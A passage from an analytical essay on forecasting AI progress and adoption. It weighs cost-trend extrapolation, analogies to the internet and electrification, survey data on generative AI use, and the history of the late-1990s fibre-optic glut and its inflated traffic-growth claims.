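They then applied the method to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. If the trend continued, the price in 2030 would be less than a fifth of its 2013 level, but the forecast's typical error was a factor of 2.8 in either direction. This implied a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

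These results make a good case for extrapolation, though the selection of technologies makes it look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear age could not have known to leave it out. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress also tended to be somewhat slower than the trend had implied.

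The tests also concern cost, while most of AI Impacts' series concern performance, so the two sets of findings do not conflict. For AI, the hindcasts support a forecast that today's level of performance will become cheaper, but they provide much less evidence about whether time horizons will keep growing.

Even the price forecast is uncertain, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better models and software cut the price of AI at a fixed score about threefold a year. That is faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, in which the fastest was DNA sequencing at 2.3-fold a year. If the relation they found holds at that speed, each year's fall would typically differ from the trend by a factor of 2.4, so the price might fall anywhere from 1.3-fold to 7-fold in a single year.

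Moore's and Wright's laws would give different forecasts if AI companies stopped increasing their output. Suppose output has doubled every year and then stays level. Under Moore's law, costs keep falling at the same rate. Under Wright's law, they fall more slowly, because the next doubling of cumulative production takes two years and the one after that takes four. It is hard to tell from historical data which law is more accurate, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case that Nagy and colleagues studied, and both laws then predict the same thing. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. The evidence is therefore weakest for the situation AI would be in after a fall in investment.

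At least one extrapolation of AI performance worked well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most other early AI forecasts did poorly, perhaps because they concerned vaguer goals such as "machine intelligence". But the chess forecast looked only two years ahead, and people remember it because it came true.

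### Using analogies more systematically

Forecasters can't rely on trends when they have no long series of measurements, as with a new law or a financial crash. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more systematic way of using comparisons in such cases. Experts list similar past situations, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each past outcome to one of the outcomes possible now. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers.

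In the test, the experts had to predict what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Those using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, and the figure rose to 60 per cent among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

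The 60 per cent may owe as much to the experts as to the method. People who know several similar conflicts, one of them at first hand, might have done better than the rest even without the method. Other tests suggest smaller gains. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) found that structured analogies improved accuracy by 5.1 per cent on average over unaided judgement, for events such as conflicts and epidemics.

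Neither study tested forecasts about technology, and choosing among a few possible decisions is easier than predicting when AI will level off. Still, the procedure would prevent the common mistake of expecting a crash, thinking of fibre first and then looking for similarities. Green and Armstrong's method would require the same person to list other investment booms too, and to rate them all before anyone worked out the forecast.

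### Doubts about the internet and promises that failed

People who expect a great deal from AI often point out that clever people once doubted the internet. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that online databases would not replace the daily newspaper. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Both were badly wrong, and people who expect a great deal from AI argue that its doubters are wrong too.

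This reference class contains only successes, because people rarely remember articles that correctly dismissed obscure products. To learn anything from the doubts about the internet, a forecaster needs to know what share of doubted technologies succeeded.

A list of predictions made before anyone knew the outcome is a better place to start. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's Technology Review selected between 2001 and 2005. The magazine's editors had consulted experts and expected each technology to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Funk found usable sales figures for 33, mostly for 2015. Of those, only four had annual sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million.

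But readers who doubted the magazine's choices would not necessarily have known what would succeed. Funk names eight technologies that the editors missed and that passed $10 billion by 2015, among them smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. The list's closest entry to smartphones was on mobile-phone viruses. Forecasters have sometimes done better. Funk cites a study that judged more than 40 per cent of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 predictions successful.

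How good the magazine's predictions look also depends on when they are checked. Natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, was on the 2001 list and had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked. In 2026 it would count among the magazine's best predictions.

Doubters have their own favourite examples. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay on AI that could do nearly all human work as cheaply as people, Ari Allyn-Feuer recalls two of his past predictions. In 2013 he wrote that the Hyperloop, a proposed train in a vacuum tube, would not work as designed, and the companies building it later abandoned the main elements of the design. In 2016 he doubted that driverless cars would be close to commercial use by 2021, as several carmakers had promised. He admits that some of his other predictions turned out less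 well. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the carmakers were wrong mainly about the timing.

AI in 2026 does not closely match either group. Most of the technologies on the magazine's list were still research projects, while AI already has many paying customers, so four successes in 33 is too low a starting estimate of its chance of finding a market. The internet of 1995 is a closer match because it also had millions of users, but a fair test would need a list of technologies that experts doubted even though they were already popular. Without such a list, Stoll's and Krugman's mistakes show only that confident doubts can be wrong.

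### Which disputes could data settle?

If the choice of cases matters this much, people may disagree about AI because they disagree about history. Fisher and Severini make this argument about two camps, the "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and the "skeptics". They argue that the camps differ less over the technology than over how technological change works in general. Some of these views are much older than AI. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, reasoning from the growth in coal production, predicted that human thought would be advancing in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

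According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions whose answers cannot be proved scientifically: whether something non-biological can be intelligent and whether people would be able to tell, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, keep a steady pace or stagnate.

They are probably right about the first, because no benchmark can prove to someone who thinks intelligence must be biological that a machine has it. But most forecasts don't depend on whether machines are intelligent. We can observe whether an AI model can complete a week's work, whatever we call the ability behind it.

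The second question is partly empirical. Farmer and Lafond measured how fast cost forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens, and found that extrapolation was still informative ten years ahead. Nobody can test a forecast for 2100 this way, so the choice for that date does rest on a view of history.

On the third, Fisher and Severini describe the future as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, and cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that continued, the world would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace. A transformationalist can accept this estimate of the past and reply that AI will supply the extra effort.

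*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the thesis some support. The review comes from the research institute RAND, and its text was drafted by language models and checked by researchers. It reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. This could be because worldviews are decisive, or because the data are too thin to force agreement.

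Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Two people who accept the same survey could therefore appear to differ by 69 years because only one of them includes adoption.

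The estimates also changed between surveys. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before, and the estimate for full automation was 48 years earlier. Views of history do not normally change that much in a year, so the researchers were presumably responding to new models. Data can also refute specific claims, as they did with the supposed inflection point in June 2025.

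Sarma and colleagues propose that people who expect slow progress should say in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. According to Faisal, the best models had reached about one working week by late 2026, so this may happen soon. It would not show how quickly firms will adopt such systems.

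## The internet as a guide to how fast AI will spread

An AI model affects the economy only when people and firms use it, however long the tasks it can complete. Forecasters who expect widespread use to take decades usually point to the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies, and they expect its effects to be similarly profound but slow to arrive. Their forecast does not depend on AI performance levelling off.

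### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, the obstacles that slow it down and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | Obstacles | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
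| Applications | A code editor with built-in AI | A capable model may not be a reliable one | Tests of how much a product helps professionals |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change | Economic statistics |

AI companies largely control the first two stages. The last two depend on people learning a tool and organisations rearranging their work around it. A better model does not necessarily speed up those last two stages.

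There are delays at every stage. Turning a method into a useful application is slow because a model can do well on a test without being much help at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Preparing a legal filing, for example, takes judgment and has no single right answer, so it is much harder to test.

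Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

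The main example of adaptation is the electrification of factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors in their old buildings, and much more from redesigning their factories around production lines. The redesign also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers, which firms could find only by experimenting.

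The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification is a good example of a delayed payoff, but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity grew rapidly after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers and the internet brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. History therefore provides better evidence for the delay than for a large eventual payoff. Narayanan similarly argues in his slides that the internet took a few decades to become part of most office work and had only small effects on productivity.

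### Why slow adoption may slow AI down

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the later stages hold back the earlier ones. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let developers test the cars in harder conditions and collect better data to improve the software again. But a car that makes mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand testing only a little each round, and the process took over two decades.

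They expect many other uses of AI to develop more like self-driving cars than like chess. Narayanan's summary is that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Firms may not want to share their data, and privacy law may stop them. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which more computing power can't speed up.

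In *Lab vs. Life*, the software engineer Steve Newman takes this argument to mean that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the results of the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need a claim that strong, because their argument is mainly about applications, and they say it would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The evidence since then fits the weaker version better. Time horizons on software tasks have doubled every few months, far too quickly for each improvement to have depended on firms reorganising first. Software is a favourable case, since a computer can check many of the answers. METR found the same models much weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newman notes that people who expect fast progress reply that a model trained on tasks a computer can check may acquire general skills that it can use elsewhere without much practice.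 If so, AI could learn in the laboratory most of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to learn from use.

### How long the internet took

The internet's common technical standards date from 1983, and the World Wide Web became public in 1991. In 1995 the US government retired the network that had been the internet's backbone, and commercial companies took over. About 14 per cent of American adults were online that year, according to the Pew Research Center. The share reached about half in 2000, three quarters in 2010 and 90 per cent in 2019. Worldwide, the internet had about a billion users in 2005.

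Part of the delay was due to computers. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most American homes didn't have one for another 20 years, as Anthropic notes in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites an estimate that computers took over 20 years to reach 80 per cent of working-age Americans and the internet about 15.

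These figures count internet users but don't measure the internet's effect on the economy. Someone who sent a few emails in 2000 counts as much as a company that had moved all its sales online. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" refers to the economic change, which took longer than the growth in users.

### The choice of starting year

The estimate comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who also made the most widely cited comparison between these technologies and *generative AI*, the kind that produces text, images or code. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), they date each technology from its first mass-market product. For the PC this is the IBM PC of 1981, and for generative AI it is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They start the internet in 1995. An interview with Deming in the Harvard Gazette (2024) gives early results:

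| Technology | Years since start | Share of US adults using it |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 3 | 20% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% |
| Generative AI | 2 | nearly 40% |

The PC's figure is for its third year because no earlier data exist. At work the difference was much smaller. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25 per cent who used PCs after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded in a draft of June 2025 that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. In the published version, which uses newer data, they concluded that it had spread faster.

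A different starting year could change the result considerably. According to Anthropic's report, AI reached roughly 40 per cent use in two years, while the internet took about five. But AI's start could equally be dated to 2020, when OpenAI offered an earlier language model, GPT-3, to software developers, and the internet's to 1991, when the web opened.

| Technology | Starting point | Years to about 40% of US adults |
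|---|---|---|
| Internet | Opening of the web, 1991 | 9 |
| Internet | Commercial backbone, 1995 | 5 |
| Generative AI | GPT-3 for developers, 2020 | 4 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 |

Generative AI spread between 1.25 and 4.5 times as fast as the internet, depending on the rows chosen. Bick and colleagues have a good reason for their choice, since few people outside the software industry could do much with GPT-3. But a "mass-market product" was harder to start using in 1995 than in 2022. Most people had to buy a computer and a modem before they could go online in 1995, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices they already owned. The Decoder points out that such differences make a direct comparison difficult.

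Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who bought an expensive PC may have used it for many more hours than most people use a chatbot. If adoption is measured in hours of use, they think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

Comparing two technologies when they had the same share of users avoids the need to choose a starting year. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) does this for 16 European countries, using a survey that has covered the internet since 2002 and generative AI since 2025. This method can show who the users are, such as how many have a degree, but not which technology spread faster, because it leaves out time.

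### Fast reach and shallow use

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide. The internet took ten years from 1995 to reach a billion users. In the United States, estimates of AI use vary widely depending on what they count. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a survey by a technology trade association. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* continues the surveys by Bick and colleagues. The Census Bureau surveys firms instead of individuals.

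| Measure in the United States | Share | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | November | Wham |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use it | 60.8% | August | Harvard University |
| Employees who use AI at work | 50% | February | TechRadar |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August | Harvard University |
| Firms that use AI | 22% | July | Census Bureau |
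| Employees who use AI at work daily | 13% | February | TechRadar |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August | Harvard University |
| Working hours saved by it | 2.1% | August | Harvard University |

The figure for firms is lower than the one for workers partly because the Census Bureau counts each firm equally, whether it is a shop with two employees or a bank with 100,000. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer has not adopted.

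The figures for workers and for hours are consistent, because

share of all hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it.

If users work average hours, they spend 13 per cent of their time with AI (5.3 / 40.5), or about five hours of a 40-hour week. They estimate that this saves them about two hours. Saved time adds to output only if people use it to produce more.

Use is also shallow within occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40 per cent of occupations, and for less than 3 per cent of job tasks. Gallup's results suggest that most organisations have not yet adapted. Among employees whose employer has adopted AI, only about one in ten strongly agree that it has transformed how their organisation works. A later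 Gallup article, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most have noticed no change in collaboration.

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from its diffusion among users. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. They also reject a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because curious people will try almost anything that everyone is talking about. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. They were right that two months was too short a period to judge by, but the slowdown didn't last, and ChatGPT's weekly users have since grown sixfold.

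The share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure of depth of use, and it has grown slowly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for August 2024, which was probably too low. Growth from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent is about 28 per cent a year, and at that rate AI would be part of half of all working hours in about 2034. If growth is measured up to August 2026 instead, when the share had fallen to 5.3 per cent, the rate is 14 per cent a year and the date is about 2044.

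Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7 per cent the previous November. By August 2026 the share had fallen to 40.5 per cent, no higher than nine months before. It is unclear why it fell. People may use AI less in summer. The surveys have averaged about 4,500 respondents, so chance alone could easily produce a change of 2 or 3 points but probably not one of nearly 5.

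These surveys measure how long workers say they use AI, so they don't count work that an AI agent does on its own. This omission matters more as AI improves. If a firm hands a whole task to an agent, its staff might even spend fewer hours using AI.

### Networks and devices that already exist

The most obvious difference between AI and the early internet is that people already have the cables, computers and modems they need to use AI. People who went online in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while prices fell, connections improved and websites multiplied, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this matters, but they think it has probably made diffusion only "slightly faster". They think diffusion feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new.

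The time it saves depends on who is adopting AI. At one elite American college, fewer than 10 per cent of students used generative AI for their studies before the spring of 2023 and over 80 per cent did by the autumn of 2024. Students work mostly with text and decide for themselves how to do it, so they faced few obstacles once the tool was available. Employees often need permission, access to company data and colleagues who will accept the result.

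Comparisons between countries also suggest that organisations matter. People in Europe and the United States have access to much the same AI models, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how many use them at work. Part of the gap comes from differences in the workers and the kinds of firm. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether firms encourage them to use AI. This is a correlation, and firms that expect to gain most from AI may encourage its use more. Still, such gaps would be hard to explain if availability were the main obstacle.

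Instant access may also bring an early slowdown, because the easiest people to reach adopt first. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick and colleagues reported that the share of working-age Americans using generative AI had risen 10 points in a year, to 54.6 per cent. By August 2026 it had risen only about 6 points more. Growth in any such share must eventually slow, and that slowdown may have begun.

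ChatGPT's reasoning models show that an AI company can sometimes remove a delay that seems to come from users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a feature that chose the right model automatically. This improvement dramatically increased the use of reasoning without users having to learn anything or change their habits, which suggests that adoption is less separate from the earlier stages than the four-stage scheme implies.

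### Open standards and owned models

Nobody owns the internet's basic standards, so anyone could build a website or browser without permission, and no company could raise the price of using the standards or withdraw them. A few companies own the leading AI models and can raise their prices or withdraw them. A firm that rebuilds its work around one model depends on the owner's prices and decisions, and some firms may adopt AI more slowly for that reason. They can't control decisions such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned release.

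Ownership of a technology can also speed up its spread, because the owner earns money when people use it and will pay to encourage them. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers get personalised advice on pesticides. In the early years of the internet, no single company had as much to gain from teaching farmers to use it.

The internet also relied on companies to provide access, and some of them had local monopolies. Some AI models are free for anyone to download and run, and a firm that is content with one of these can avoid depending on the model's developer, much as it can with an open standard. It is therefore hard to say whether private ownership makes AI spread faster or slower than the internet did.

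### Connecting people or doing their work

The internet's value to each user depends partly on how many other people are online. Email was of little use to someone whose friends and customers did not have it. Such services tend to grow slowly at first and faster as more people join. A chatbot is useful even to its first user, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think it is unfair to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of social networks. For the same reason, AI lacks one of the forces that kept the internet growing later on.

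A more important difference is that AI may do the work itself. Firms had to redesign jobs to suit electricity and the internet, but Newman suggests, as Nielsen does, that AI could adapt to the job instead. A firm can give a task to a new employee or contractor without rebuilding its offices. If it could hand the task to an AI agent in the same way, much of the delay seen with electrification would disappear.

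Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be so easy, because they find that AI usually speeds up parts of the work that were not holding it up. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the time that a process needs and does it *s* times as fast. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If drafting documents takes 30 per cent of the time in a court case and AI does it instantly, the case still takes 70 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The rest of the time may be spent waiting for a judge, which a better model does not shorten.

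Narayanan also gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would clearly be better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan can't identify a particular ability that explains this and suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. But radiologists work under strict regulation, and someone has to be legally responsible for a diagnosis, so the example is less informative about software or customer service, where firms can replace people more freely.

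Of the three differences, this one gives the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than the internet did. It does not apply fully yet, because someone still has to check the work. If AI becomes more reliable, the internet's history will be a poorer guide to how fast AI spreads.

### Can the argument be refuted?

Newman also suggests that slow organisations may not determine how fast AI spreads, because new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are still running pilot projects. Countries with little regulation could likewise take business from cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and legal liability to limit this. Their answer is convincing for hospitals but less so for industries where mistakes do little harm. Even there, new firms need time to win customers, so competition would shorten the delay without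 removing it.

Others object that AI might improve itself so quickly that past technologies are no guide to it. Scott Alexander treats this as the central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. The investment firm Citadel Securities makes much the same argument. As *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) summarises it, AI may speed up its own development, but people and institutions won't necessarily adopt it any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that self-improving AI would make this more likely.

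Some critics question whether the thesis is specific enough to be proved wrong. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. If AI would still count as normal technology then, it is hard to see what would not. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether it is true.

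Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They call their thesis a "very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. The thesis is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this gives society many chances to shape the outcome. They say it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because, they say, such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions.

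This reply supports the causal account but not the timetable. The claim that AI has to be in use before it changes the economy is compatible with almost any future, including one in which the process takes five years. The forecast that it will take decades could much more easily be proved wrong. If AI were doing most office work by 2032 and firms had reorganised around it, the forecast would be wrong even though all four stages had taken place. So even people who find the four stages obvious still need a reason to expect them to take decades. That reason has to come from evidence about how long each stage takes, and there are fewer than four years of evidence on adaptation to generative AI.

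## How the fibre-optic boom became a glut

The internet took decades to change the economy, but in the late 1990s telecommunications companies built networks as if most of its growth would come within a few years. Traffic roughly doubled each year, but many of the companies still went bankrupt because they had expected far faster growth, had borrowed based on that expectation, and had together built so much capacity that its price collapsed.

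The boom followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. American long-distance companies had competed since the 1980s, but in most places a single company still controlled the local telephone lines. The Act opened local markets to new companies and required the existing local companies to lease them parts of their networks. In return, the existing companies could apply to sell long-distance service. Start-ups such as Winstar and McLeodUSA raised money to enter the local market, while Level 3, Qwest and Global Crossing laid fibre between cities or under oceans. Investors paid for so many long-distance networks because they believed a forecast of demand; the Act did not require anyone to build them.

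### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

*The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in April 1998, said that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". A later page credited the estimate to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNet ran one of the largest internet *backbones*, the long-distance lines that connect local networks. The Associated Press sent the figure to newspapers and attributed it to the government.

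Several people have looked for the origin of the claim. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, 2002) traces it to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an industry report whose account starts with a WorldCom press release from February 1997. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) reports that the Commerce Department's notes cite a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. The department made the claim twice, with a separate note each time, so it may have had more than one source.

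The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explained in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that O'Dell was mostly describing the capacity of UUNet's own network, not the traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in May 2000, O'Dell said this capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year he wrote in an email that capacity was growing eightfold a year while traffic was only doubling. WorldCom gave Dreazen a similar explanation and denied any intention to mislead. But in September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer was still telling the Washington Post that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

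The difference matters because the growth compounds. A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows each year by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.5.

A quantity that doubles every 100 days is about 25,000 times as large after four years, while one that doubles every year is 16 times as large. A company deciding in early 1998 how much capacity to have by the end of 2001 would therefore have built about 1,500 times as much under the faster forecast as under the slower one.

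### What the measurements showed

Anyone could check such claims until the end of 1994, because the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the main backbone and published its traffic. Private carriers then took over and did not publish their figures, so Odlyzko and K. G. Coffman, who both worked at AT&T's research laboratories, had to estimate total traffic from partial data.

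In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko estimated internet traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways. About 20 million home accounts were each online for 25 hours a month, receiving some 5,000 bits a second. Together they received about 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a million million bytes), and offices, which had more computers than homes, would at least double that. The public exchange points where carriers handed traffic to one another carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. If that was 30 per cent of all backbone traffic, as they guessed, the total was 4,000 terabytes a month. The carrier MCI reported 170 terabytes a week, and its market share of 20 to 30 per cent implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

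These estimates are imprecise, but they agree well enough to rule out the growth rate UUNet claimed. Coffman and Odlyzko later extended the series to 2000 in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | With doubling every 100 days |
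|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. In 1995 and 1996, when web browsers became popular and millions of households went online, backbone traffic grew about 100-fold, doubling about every 110 days. Inktomi's white paper used no data from after 1996, so the growth rate that the Commerce Department published came from a spurt that had already ended.

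By 2000, simple arithmetic was enough to show, without traffic data, that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling at that rate since the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Each of the world's 500 million internet users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

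People with access to good information repeated the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. When Level 3 presented its results for the third quarter of 2000, its head, James Crowe, told financial analysts that such growth proved fibre would soon run short. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), Odlyzko later attributed this partly to self-interest, since companies and their executives gained while the boom lasted.

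Jack Grubman, an analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in 1998 that people would use whatever bandwidth was available, just as they fill up an attic. His argument to investors did not depend on any growth rate. Coffman and Odlyzko found a case that tests it. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. JANET described brisk use and suppressed demand in its press release, but according to its own statistics, traffic rose by less than a third. The link's *utilisation*, the share of its capacity in use, fell from nearly 60 per cent on working days to about 35.

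Most households could not have made much use of the new networks' capacity. The Commerce Department calculated that a three-and-a-half-minute video clip took 46 minutes to download over a typical home modem. More fibre between cities did not shorten the download, because the telephone line to the house limited its speed.

### Many networks on the same routes

According to Dreazen, more than a dozen companies built expensive networks to profit from the expected traffic. By 2003 Laser Focus World counted some 40 companies with internet backbones. They mostly connected the same large cities. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which represents equipment makers, found that carriers had laid the vast majority of new fibre on the same main routes, while some routes to smaller cities still needed more (report summarised in Cabling Installation & Maintenance, *Data driven demand continues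 to increase use of long-haul networks*, 2002).

A company cannot tell from a forecast of total demand how much of that demand it will win. Suppose ten companies each expect to carry a fifth of the traffic and build for it. Together they will build twice the capacity needed, even if the forecast is exactly right. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, therefore thought it unfair to blame only the company that had started the rumour. "Nobody forced these companies to build so many redundant networks", he told Dreazen.

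Each company also laid far more fibre than it expected to need soon, because most of the cost of a cable is in acquiring the land rights and digging the trench, and extra strands of glass add little. Builders put up to 432 strands in a cable and left empty ducts beside it for later. Installed strands that carry no traffic are called *dark fibre*. Some dark fibre is a sensible reserve, since digging again is expensive, but it made less sense for many companies to dig parallel trenches and put a separate reserve in each.

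### How each strand came to carry more

Meanwhile, engineers were multiplying the capacity of each fibre. A laser sends data through a fibre as rapid pulses of infrared light, and until the mid-1990s most fibres carried only one wavelength. *Wavelength-division multiplexing* (WDM) uses many lasers, each tuned to a slightly different wavelength that serves as an independent channel. A device at one end combines the beams, and another at the far end separates them, much as a prism splits white light. Amplifiers containing the element erbium strengthen all the channels together along the way, so a carrier does not need separate equipment for each channel every few dozen kilometres.

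The capacity of a route is

number of strands × channels per strand × bits per second in each channel.

Digging trenches adds strands of fibre, but a network's capacity also depends on how many channels each strand carries and how fast each channel is. Upgrading a strand from one channel of 2.5 gigabits a second to 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second raises its capacity 320-fold, to 800 gigabits a second, without any digging. Odlyzko estimated that in late 2002 all the internet backbones in the United States together carried an average of about 300 gigabits a second, less than half of what one such upgraded strand could have handled.

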